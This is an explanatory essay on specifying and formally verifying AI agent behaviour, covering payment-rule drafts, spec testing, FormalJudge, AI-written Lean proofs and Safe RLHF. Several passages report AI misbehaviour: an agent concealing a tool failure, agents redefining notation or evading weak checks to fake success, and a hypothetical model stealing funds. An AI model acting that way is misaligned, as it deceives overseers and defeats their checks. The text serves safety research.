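Suppose the chair supplier sends its invoice for £4,200 against the order for £4,000, and the agent pays £4,000 today and £200 tomorrow. Neither payment is larger than £4,000, so the agent has obeyed Draft 1 and still overpaid by £200. The gate's rule closes this gap:

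Draft 2: the payments against an order never add up to more than its total.

An agent that never pays anyone obeys both drafts. Doing nothing satisfies any rule that only forbids actions, so the company also has to say what the agent must do:

Draft 3 requires that Draft 2 holds and that, within 30 days of a delivery, the payments total at least the value of the goods delivered so far.

The deadline matters because if the rule said only that the agent must pay "eventually", the agent could keep putting off a payment without breaking the rule at any particular moment. The gate cannot enforce this new part of the rule because it can refuse a payment but can't make the agent request one.

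| What the agent does | Acceptable? | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays £4,000 a week after the chairs arrive | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Pays £4,200 at once | No | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Pays £4,000, then £200 | No | Allows | Rejects | Rejects |
| Pays nothing after the chairs arrive | No | Allows | Allows | Rejects |
| Pays £4,000 for chairs that never arrive | No | Allows | Allows | Allows |
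| Pays £4,000 into a thief's account | No | Allows | Allows | Allows |

A rule can also be too strict. If it required every payment to equal the order's total, the company could not pay £2,400 for the first 60 chairs while it waited for the rest. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an AI-written rule with both faults, for a program that swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters alone. The rule requires only that a small letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every small letter into Q would pass. The rule also excludes valid inputs such as "+". A verifier accepted the program under this rule.

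### Ways to catch a bad rule

Only the user can say whether a rule is correct, as Lahiri observes in *Intent Formalization* (2026). Users often can't read formal logic, but they can judge examples. TiCoder, a tool Lahiri describes, has a language model write several programs for the same request, looks for an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. For a request to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. By answering no, the user establishes that the result should not repeat elements.

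For the invoice rule, a tool of this kind would find that Drafts 1 and 2 treat a payment of £4,000 followed by one of £200 differently, and would prompt the finance manager to choose between them. If each question rules out half the remaining readings, four questions are enough to choose among 16. But the user can only choose among readings the model has generated. If every reading ignores deliveries, none of the questions will be about them.

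In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. It also measured how well people judged code, which is only indirect evidence of how well they would judge a formal rule.

#### Deliberately wrong programs

Mutation testing checks whether a rule rejects programs known to be wrong. A tester makes a small change to a correct program and runs the verifier again. In the payment gate, the tester might replace the condition P + x ≤ O with x ≤ O, so that the gate no longer counts earlier payments. The altered gate violates Draft 2 but still satisfies Draft 1, which shows that Draft 1 is too weak.

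Testers can also alter a program's outputs to see whether a rule rejects the wrong ones. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system that flips true and false, adds small amounts to numbers and deletes items from lists. If the rule accepts a wrong output or rejects a right one, the system sends that case back to the language model, which revises the rule.

Such tests can find faults that experts miss. Lahiri describes an AI-written rule for finding the shared elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled the rule "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Automated testing showed that an empty list always satisfies this rule. Draft 2 has the same fault, because it limits what the agent may pay without requiring it to pay anything.

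*SpecRL* (2026) scores a rule by the share of wrong outputs it rejects. In the table above, the three drafts reject 20%, 40% and 60% of the unacceptable conduct. If nobody had thought of missing chairs or thieves, the table would lack its last two rows and Draft 3 would score 100%. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) measured this problem by making wrong programs in two ways, with fixed rules and with a language model. In some settings, about 20% of the rules that seemed complete when tested with one kind of wrong program turned out to be incomplete with the other.

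Mutation testing can also reject a good rule. If the tester changes a payment's date from day 10 to day 12, Draft 3 correctly accepts it because both dates are within 30 days, but the test counts this as a missed error. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) warns of such false rejections wherever a task has more than one valid output.

#### Rules that are true of everything

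A rule is vacuous if it holds whatever the program does, which can happen when its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a model writes the assumptions that every order has a total above zero, that a cancelled order has a total of zero, and that the company has cancelled at least one order. No situation fits all three, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a verifier could prove that the agent never overpays and could also prove the opposite. A vacuity check guards against this by looking for at least one situation in which all the assumptions hold.

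The system in *Containment Verification* (2026) runs three checks on an AI-written specification before attempting the final proof. The specification must be well formed, it must not be true of every possible program, and it must fail when a language model inserts a plausible error. Draft 2 would pass the second check because it rules out some conduct. A tester would find its fault only by trying an agent that does nothing.

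#### Translating back into plain language

A model can also explain its rule to the user in ordinary words. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements and explain how each part of the formula matched the text. In the logic they used, G means "always" and F means "eventually". A translation of the company's wish to pay for what it receives might be

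G (delivered → F paid)

The explanation would be that whenever the goods have been delivered, the company eventually pays. A finance manager who reads this may notice that the rule sets no deadline for payment. Newcomb and Ochoa also describe nl2spec, a tool that matches each phrase of the request to a part of the formula, so users can correct one part without rewriting the whole formula.

The explanation may be wrong too. A model that has just read the request might describe the rule it was supposed to write instead of the one it wrote. A second model given only the formula would avoid that error, though it could still misread the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa asked how accurate and consistent the models are, so their study does not show how many mistakes non-experts catch with such explanations.

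### How accurate the models are

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, gave six models 164 short programming problems, each with a correct program, and asked them to write a formal rule for each. A language model then tried to prove that the rule accepted various examples. The rule passed if the model could prove this for every correct example, about 756 per problem, and for none of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote passing rules for 28% of the problems, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, for 1.2%.

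Some of these failures reflect the models' weakness at writing proofs. When Yang and colleagues tested rules that human experts had written and reviewed, the best of the six models could prove for only 30.5% of problems that the experts' rule accepted all the correct examples. A missing proof is therefore poor evidence that a rule is wrong. The newest models in the study date from late 2025.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports similar accuracy for translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main findings their lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas.

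#### Rules that copy the bug

A rule matters most when the program is wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models plain-language requirements together with 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs, without saying which programs were faulty. Each model wrote a rule faithful to the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs.

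The verifier accepted the program in 185 of the 2,709 attempts on faulty programs. In 74 of these, the rule was too weak to expose the bug, and in the other 111, the rule matched the buggy behavior. A model that sees a gate checking each payment separately might likewise write Draft 1, whatever the company asked for, and the verifier would then approve the faulty gate.

Most correct programs also failed verification, so a pass is more informative than a failure. With both the requirement and the code as input, 18.5% of attempts on correct programs passed, compared with 6.8% on faulty ones. If half of all programs are correct, a program that passes is correct 18.5 / (18.5 + 6.8) = 73% of the time. The figure is 61% for GPT-5.4-mini and 87% for the stronger GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues also found that having the model reason about the code in plain language predicted correctness better than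 the formal rules did.

These results probably understate what the models can do. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the tests could not classify about 42% of GPT-5.5's well-formed rules, some of which may have been right. In a more elaborate method, the models first worked out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone, then revised the rule in response to the verifier. This raised the share of faulty programs with a faithful rule from 25.0% to 29.5%. Revision is also risky, because a faithful rule should fail on a faulty program, and a model that treats this failure as a mistake in the rule may change the rule to match the bug.

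Models seem to do better in narrow fields. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system that turned the written standards for 20 network formats into specifications in a specialised language, from which a compiler generated verified code. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports correct translations in three scenarios involving physical control systems. Its method first sets aside requirements that the system's formal model cannot check, so the language model does not have to translate them into formulas.

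An incomplete rule can still be useful. Lahiri reports that in a test on hundreds of real bugs in Java programs, AI-written rules caught one in eight, including some that an established tool had missed.

### From conduct to facts

The gate's rule uses only numbers from the company's records, but many rules about conduct depend on facts that someone has to interpret. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model answers narrow questions about what an agent did and a conventional program combines the answers. They reason that an AI judge asked for an overall verdict may overlook one of several conditions, but can usually answer a single narrow question.

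In their example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the trip is by air, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that leaves New York on 15 March and lands on 16 March. It also books a hotel for three nights from 15 March, for $300. FormalJudge checks the trip in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the request into facts to establish: whether there is a flight, the total cost, the budget, the arrival date and the check-in date.
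2. Ordinary code reads the facts that are already in structured form, such as prices. A language model extracts the others, and for each one it sees only the relevant part of the record.
3. The system writes the rules in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Here the total cost must be at most the budget and, if there is a flight, the check-in date must not be earlier than the arrival date.
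4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, applies the rules to the facts. The cost is fine, since 750 ≤ 800, but 15 March is earlier than 16 March, so the trip fails.

The verdict is right, but the rule is less strict than the request. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the rule also accepts any later day. It would allow a booking from 20 March, which would leave the traveller without a room for four nights. Testing the rule on that wrong booking would have revealed the error.

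#### What the results show

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on the behavior of seven agent models and report an average gain in accuracy of 16.6% over AI judges. In their detailed results, the average gain over a plain AI judge was about 28 percentage points at detecting agents that hide failures, 16 at detecting unsafe conduct, and 9 at checking errands such as ordering food and booking travel. The overall gain was about 11 points over an AI judge that could write and run its own checks in Python.

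In one hidden failure, an agent was asked to summarise a file on media ethics, but its tool couldn't open it. The agent wrote a polished memo anyway and didn't mention the problem. A plain AI judge classified this as honest. FormalJudge found that the tool had failed and that the agent had given a substantial answer without disclosing any problem, which its rule counts as deception. With this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters was more than 90% accurate when judging agents with 72 billion.

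It is unclear how much of this gain comes from formal logic. The researchers created the dishonest runs by breaking the agents' tools or giving them irrelevant files. FormalJudge's 15 questions, which the plain judge did not have, cover exactly those problems. Once the facts are known, applying the rule is a short calculation that any program could do, so FormalJudge's main advantage may be a good checklist.

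Zhou and colleagues also showed agents the rules they had broken and let them try again. On the test of unsafe conduct, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds. It reached 83.5% and 85.5% with two other ways of prompting it to revise its answers. Qwen-7B, one of the weaker agents, rose only from 30.8% to 49.4%.

The 99.8% figure is less impressive than it looks, because agents could retry until they passed the check or ran out of rounds. If every attempt had an independent 70.7% chance of passing, 99.3% of tasks would pass within four attempts even if the agent learned nothing. Real attempts at the same task are not independent, and the other kinds of feedback helped much less, so showing the rule probably helped. But the agent may have learned to satisfy the check without becoming safer. For instance, the rule against phishing forbids clicking on a suspicious link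 or encouraging the user to click without a warning, so an agent that never opens an email obeys it.

Enforcement on real tasks can have a similar result. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes and, in most settings, completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly.

#### Labels and facts that may be wrong

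AI systems also supplied many of the reference labels used to measure FormalJudge's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues describe these labels as a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but their appendix gives different details for each test. Claude Opus 4.5 alone supplied the labels for the errands, and it was also the judge in the main comparison. The labels for the hidden failures came from how the researchers had set up each run, which makes those results more trustworthy. Where a model supplied the label, accuracy means agreement with that model, so if FormalJudge makes the same mistake as the model, its answer counts as correct.

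The solver also cannot correct a wrong fact. Suppose the company's rule lets the agent pay only into an account that belongs to the supplier, and a language model has to identify the account's owner. If the forged email causes the model to label the thief's account as the supplier's, Z3 correctly deduces from this false fact that the payment obeys the rule, and the money goes to the thief.

Small error rates also add up. If the model gets each fact right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three facts in the media ethics case right 94% of the time, and all 15 facts right 74% of the time. Not every wrong fact changes the verdict, but the solver cannot detect which facts are wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to the language models that break down the request and extract the facts, and they accept that formal verification cannot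 solve this problem.

They also claim that the system is immune to persuasion because the solver never reads the agent's explanations. But the model that extracts the facts reads the agent's final answer to decide whether the agent disclosed a problem, and it might count a vague remark that "some sections were hard to read" as disclosure. A company can avoid this risk for some facts by taking them from a source that the agent and its correspondents cannot alter, such as a list of bank accounts that staff have confirmed by phone.

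### Whether people can say what they want

Every method of testing a rule assumes that someone can recognise a wrong one. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is optimistic that people can. Fermat's Last Theorem is short to state, but its proof is long and beyond most people. A proof checker can check the proof, so a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem's meaning. Miranda argues that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. Even so, he thinks that knowing what we want may be the part we cannot hand over to machines. He also considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof.

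The comparison with Fermat works only if the meaning is settled before anyone formalises it. Mathematicians agree on what a whole number is, but a finance manager may never have considered whether to pay for 60 chairs when the other 40 are late. The manager would form a preference only when asked, and it might be different after a supplier had gone bankrupt while waiting for its money. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the British research programme of that name, Ammann asks for tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, to help when their knowledge of what they want is tacit, partial or spread across several people.

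When people can judge cases but cannot state the general rule they are applying, the company can formalise the parts it is clear about, such as the limit on payments, and leave the rest to raters.

### Whose wishes the rule contains

Draft 3 gives the company 30 days to pay. The company might prefer 90, and a small supplier with wages to pay might want the money on delivery. A verifier can prove compliance with any of these deadlines, so a proof doesn't help anyone choose between them. Ammann's plan proposes that the people affected deliberate over such choices and suggests combining their preferences with mathematical bargaining solutions.

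The best-known bargaining solution, John Nash's, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose the company gains d from a delay of d days, and the supplier gains 90 − d. The product d(90 − d) is largest at 45 days. If the company could get 30 days' credit from another supplier, its gain would be only d − 30, and the product (d − 30)(90 − d) would be largest at 60 days. The formula gives a precise answer, but it favours the side that needs the deal less, and the people affected would still have to decide whether that is fair.

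A language model can make this sort of choice without anyone discussing it. In one of FormalJudge's cases, a user asks an agent to send a customer list to an outside marketing agency. Under the rule, this is unsafe unless the agent first warns the user and asks for confirmation. The rule protects the customers, who are not part of the conversation, and slightly inconveniences the user. Many people would approve of the rule, but neither the user nor the customers chose it.

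### Whether human values belong in the specification

Experience with verified software raises a more basic doubt about whether a specification for advanced AI should describe human values at all. The specification is part of a proof's trusted base, meaning everything the proof takes for granted and people must therefore examine. The more complex a specification is, the more likely it is to contain an unnoticed mistake, partly because its requirements interact. Ten requirements form 45 pairs that might conflict, and 100 form 4,950. Human values are especially hard to specify because they did not evolve to be easy to describe in code.

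Software engineers can sometimes avoid a complicated specification by proving something about a larger system. A proof about a program written in C normally relies on a formal definition of the C language, and an error in that definition could make the proof worthless. If the engineers also verify the compiler, which turns the program into machine instructions, they can state the final theorem in terms of what the machine does. The definition of C is then only a step inside the proof, so people no longer have to trust it. Similarly, an advanced AI system might build its own detailed model of people to achieve a simpler goal, and the specification that people audit would not need to include that model.

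Writing down human values as a specification also carries a moral risk. Someone who did this 150 years ago might have counted only people of their own race. A specification written today could lock in exclusions, perhaps of animals, that later generations will find just as wrong.

The compiler example works because engineers can say what the machine should do without mentioning C. For alignment, researchers would have to find a simple goal that does not mention human values, then show that achieving it leads to results people would endorse. Showing this would require some account of what people endorse, so researchers would still face much of the difficulty they tried to keep out of the specification. No such goal has won general acceptance.

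## Proofs written by AI, checked by machine and audited by people

Once a company has a specification it trusts, someone has to prove that the program satisfies it. Experts used to do this by hand, which could take years. AI systems now write proofs, some millions of lines long, about software that people use every day. A proof checker checks every step, so people only have to examine the trusted base.

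This method now works on real software and moves most of the human work from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. Most of the remaining danger is in the trusted base. An AI agent can satisfy the checker by proving something easier than what people meant, and people who no longer write the proofs have fewer chances to notice.

### A proof that nobody has to read

Lean is a language for writing programs, mathematical statements and proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks the proofs. In Lean, the main property of the payment gate looks like this, with amounts in whole pence:

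```
theorem gate_safe (P x O : Nat) (h : P ≤ O) :
    (if P + x ≤ O then P + x else P) ≤ O := by
  split <;> assumption
```

The first two lines are the statement. If the amount paid so far, P, is at most the order's total, O, then it is still at most O after the gate handles a request for x. `Nat` means a whole number that is zero or more. The last line is the proof, an instruction for Lean to treat payment and refusal as separate cases and to look for each conclusion among the facts it already has. Lean turns this into a full chain of steps, and the kernel checks every one.

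This proof is one line long, but a proof about a larger program might have a million lines. The company would still read only the statement and the definitions it uses, and it would not matter who wrote the rest.

An AI system can therefore work by trial and error. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a system in which a language model writes proof steps, Lean checks them, and the model uses the error messages in its next attempt. The system tried 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. The other 344 attempts wasted computing time but did not produce a false theorem. In a later test, the simplest version, just a model and Lean in a loop, also solved all nine.

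Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is correct. In 5,000 attempts, the model has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and a sound checker will identify it. A human reader who wrongly approves one in 100 bad proofs would approve about 50 bad ones along with about five correct ones. A more capable model also writes longer and subtler proofs, which are harder for a person to judge. The checker takes longer to check them but applies the same rules to each step.

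### Signal's encryption code

The largest published example in software is AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that Google DeepMind presented in November 2026. DeepMind used it to verify the code behind the encryption of Signal, a messaging app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same encryption protocol.

According to the news site Libnanews, the proofs cover libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation, compiled for Linux on Arm processors. They include PQXDH, which two people use to first agree on a shared secret, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. If a thief copies the keys from someone's phone, earlier messages should stay secret because nobody can work out the old keys from the new ones. Later messages should become secret again once the phones have exchanged fresh keys, if the thief no longer has access.

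According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, people set the scope of the work and wrote instructions for several kinds of agent, such as specification writers and proof workers. The agents wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the operating system's calls. People and models then wrote the security specifications. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification and that agents built on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs.

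| Part | Approximate lines of Lean | Who has to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications and description of the machine | 26,000 | People |
| Proofs about the protocol's mathematics | 1.2 million | Lean |
| Proofs that the compiled program behaves as described | 5.3 million | Lean |

There are about 250 lines of proof for each line that people have to trust. At a minute a line, one person could read the trusted part in about 11 working weeks but would need more than 50 working years to read the proofs.

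The agents also audited the result and marked about one per cent of the codebase for people to recheck. The audit relies on AI judgement rather than proof, so it could miss a bad definition. For example, if the agents' description of the processor gave one instruction the wrong effect, Lean would still accept proofs based on that description, even though the real processor behaves differently.

DeepMind verified the compiled program instead of the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler or a formal definition of the source language. The verification company Galois points out in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* that the field has dozens of incompatible definitions of C alone.

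#### What the proof assumes

The proofs do not cover the low-level cryptographic components. They assume that each one meets its contract, a statement of what the component does. If a real component breaks its contract, the theorems about Signal no longer apply to the real program. Other assumptions are mathematical. PQXDH is designed to keep messages secret even from someone with a quantum computer, but its method for confirming who is at the other end still depends on an older kind of mathematical assumption.

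Other projects have begun to verify components of this sort. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which verified two widely used libraries without changing their code. One verification was new, and the other was an independent second proof. Combining such results with a proof like DeepMind's takes care, because the contract in one project has to match the theorem in the other. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) cites a review of security proofs for quantum key distribution. The review found gaps, including incompatible assumptions where a proof combined results from different papers. Putting the whole argument into one Lean project helps, because Lean will not apply a theorem until someone has supplied everything it assumes.

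#### The test with old defects

DeepMind's proofs revealed no new flaws in Signal, which could mean that the code is good or that the specifications are too weak to expose its faults. To help tell which, the researchers took a separate copy of the code and put back two real defects that had already been fixed. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

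This is much better evidence than a failure to find a proof, which might only mean that the agents were not good enough. It shows that the specifications rule out those two defects. But the test covered only two defects, both already known, so it gives little idea of how many unknown kinds of defect the specifications would miss.

The work took four weeks. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) notes that DeepMind had a head start because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. It also notes that Google would not disclose the cost. Signal Shot, a public project that began in April 2026, aims to verify the whole app as well as the protocol.

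### The Riemann Hypothesis

Ten days after DeepMind's announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, which no person could check by hand, rather than as an ordinary paper.

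One day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that members of the two communities ran several independent proof checkers on an inert export, a copy of the proof with no code that a malicious author could use to interfere with the check. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that they compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the proof uses no extra unproven assumptions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

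The statement was the easy part to audit. Mathematicians had spent 160 years agreeing on it, and people had already put it into Mathlib, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before there was any proof to fit it to. The checkers therefore only had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement, which they did with two independent tools. Signal's specifications had no such reference, so experts had to decide what 26,000 lines should say.

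By early December 2026, nobody had reported an error in the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize for the problem, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims. No person, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof, so for now confidence in it depends on the checkers.

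### Benchmarks and costs

Benchmarks of verified programming usually give an AI system a specification and require a proof, or both a program and a proof. The highest recent scores come from a company that sells a proving system, so they need independent confirmation. In *Aleph prover*, Logical Intelligence claims that its system scored 100% on Verina, a set of short programming problems in Lean, compared with 96.8% for a rival system, Aristotle. On 100 tasks from real software, it claims 94%, compared with 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. If the Verina figures are right, that benchmark is now too easy to distinguish the best systems.

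Models scored far lower when Yang and colleagues asked them to write the specification. The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, but they fit DeepMind's experience that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove."

Research papers give better evidence about larger programs. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, using 125,000 lines of proof. Verification from scratch cost an estimated few dollars per line of program, but this varied widely between algorithms and models. CryptoProver reports that full verification took 11.4 hours and $467 of model use, but only after people had supplied the top-level contracts and a library of trusted facts. Its proofs don't cover the faster versions of the code that use special processor instructions.

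Existing proofs make new ones quicker to write. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took six years to develop. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel ported it to Lean in six weeks, but they had the finished proofs to work from.

### How a bad proof gets accepted

An agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof is optimising against the checker, much as RLHF optimises against a reward model. If one attempt in 1,000 exploits a loophole in the checks, an agent that makes 5,000 attempts will probably find it. People who write proofs by hand rarely search that hard for loopholes.

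#### Faults in the checker

Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. One defence is to run versions of the kernel written in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, also have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs assume, among other things, that the underlying logic is consistent, so they reduce but don't eliminate what people have to trust.

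#### Hidden assumptions

The kernel checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists the usual ways in which a file can assume something it ought to prove. It can declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. It can contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which leaves everything that depends on it unproved. Or it can use a shortcut that has the compiler do part of the checking, and the compiler is a far larger program than the kernel.

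Axioms and `sorry` placeholders are easy to find, because one command lists every axiom behind a theorem, and `sorry` shows up in the list. Someone who claimed an earlier proof of the Riemann Hypothesis told the Lean Community forum that the first version had been more of a sketch, and that a new one removed all axioms and placeholders. The hypothesis still remained open until Alpöge's proof. A file can pass the axiom check and prove nothing of interest, because the check doesn't cover conditions in the theorem itself. For example, the theorem "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then the Riemann Hypothesis is true" needs no axioms.

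*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a subtler trick from a Google DeepMind experiment. Some agents reported that others had "solved" problems with local notation, which can change what a symbol means within a file. If a file redefined ≤ so that it held between any two numbers, the gate's theorem would look the same but guarantee nothing. The defence is to compare the theorem with a reference statement that the agent cannot edit, after Lean has replaced all notation with the underlying definitions.

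#### Proofs of the wrong statement

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, and reports defects that the proofs did not catch. One encoder was correct for only one of the parameter settings it was supposed to support. A procedure for deriving keys had its parts in the wrong order but met every condition the verifier checked, which could happen if, for example, the specification required only a key of the right length. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

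The gate's theorem could fail in the same way, because it assumes that x is never negative. Suppose the real program allows negative numbers, and the agent has already paid the full £4,000 when it requests a payment of −£1,000. The program lowers P to £3,000, the bank rejects the payment, and the agent can then pay another £1,000. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the program the company is running.

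The only reliable way to catch this is for a person to compare the statement with the program and its purpose. When the company Succinct used Claude to verify a cryptographic protocol, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* says that people may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean for a full protocol, although this was still much easier than checking the original argument by hand. Claude sped up the review by writing a document that set the Lean beside plain English, but reviewers still had to read the Lean because Claude had written the English too.

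### Errors that people used to find by proving

People who write proofs by hand often discover errors in the specification when the proof gets stuck. For example, in *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023) found problems with the first version of PQXDH when they modelled it in two verification tools, and they worked with Signal's developers to improve it. If an AI system does the proof, people may lose this source of corrections.

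Suppose a programmer tries to prove that the gate's figure P always equals what the bank has actually paid. The proof fails for negative requests, and the programmer realises the gate has a fault. An agent told to complete the same proof could instead add the assumption that x is never negative. The kernel would accept the proof, and the company would receive it with one more assumption among perhaps hundreds.

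The loss is avoidable. DeepMind's researchers said that writing specifications against real code was "a stress test for the literature", which suggests that the work still exposed weak points in published descriptions. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents a way to protect the long-term memory of AI agents, comes with a list of the corrections its specification needed once the team put the proof into Lean. If agents had to record every condition they added and every point where a proof failed, people could review those records without reading the proof.

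People also still do some of the hardest proving. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the part of the Move programming language that controls how programs share data. Lean FRO (2026) reports that this took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but new proof strategies needed human insight. Reasoning across function calls took two days. People are most likely to notice that a specification is wrong while working on difficult steps like these, and better models will take over more of them. None of these cases measures how many errors people miss as a result.

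### The program and the model that wrote it

A proof that a program is correct is not evidence that the model that wrote it is aligned. A misaligned model could write a correct payment gate with a valid proof, and later use a stolen password to pay itself from the company's account through the bank's website. The kernel would still be correct to accept the proof, because it checks only the argument, not the author. This also makes the method useful for safety, because a company can use a verified program from a model it does not trust.

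A dishonest model can also exploit whatever the specification leaves open. Under Draft 3 of the payment rule, a verifier would accept a program that pays one favoured supplier at once and makes its competitors wait the full 30 days. DeepMind's proof would probably not catch a version of the Signal app with extra code that copies people's messages, because the theorem covers only the encryption library.

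An untrusted model should therefore not have the final say on the specification. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, told Wired he does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs. He compared this to taking an exam you wrote yourself.

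## Training from feedback under tested or proven limits

Developers have to use feedback to teach a model whatever they cannot specify, but ordinary RLHF makes harm less likely without setting a limit on it. They can add a limit by bounding harm during training, testing the model before accepting it, rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check, or using preferences to choose only among behaviours that obey a formal rule.

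These limits differ greatly in strength. A bound used only during training guarantees nothing about the finished model. A test can show that harm is rare in situations like those tested, but showing that it is extremely rare takes millions of samples. A formal rule can cover every case, but only for the things it specifies.

### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

A rater who gives one overall preference has to weigh a helpful but dangerous answer against a safe refusal. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated judgements of helpfulness from judgements of safety. Raters marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

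The team fitted a reward model, R, to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, C, to the judgements of harm. C is above zero for answers it classes as harmful. Ideally, C would be at most zero for every answer, but reinforcement learning cannot easily ensure that, so the method limits the average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. The Lagrangian method, a standard way to handle such limits, combines both parts into one score:

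average R − λ × (average C + d), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between adjusting the model to raise this score and adjusting λ, the weight on harm. It raises λ if the average cost is over the limit and lowers λ if it is under.

Suppose a supplier asks the invoice agent why its payment is late. A frank reply would reveal another supplier's confidential dispute, and has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. A careful reply has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. With d = 0, and ignoring the penalty for leaving the starting model, the frank reply scores 3 − 2λ and the careful one 2 + λ. Training favours the frank reply when λ is below 1/3 and the careful one when λ is above 1/3. The two replies balance when one in three is frank, because the average cost is then zero.

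The limit therefore allows a third of replies to be harmful, as long as careful replies offset them. Setting d = 0.5 would reduce that share to a sixth. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

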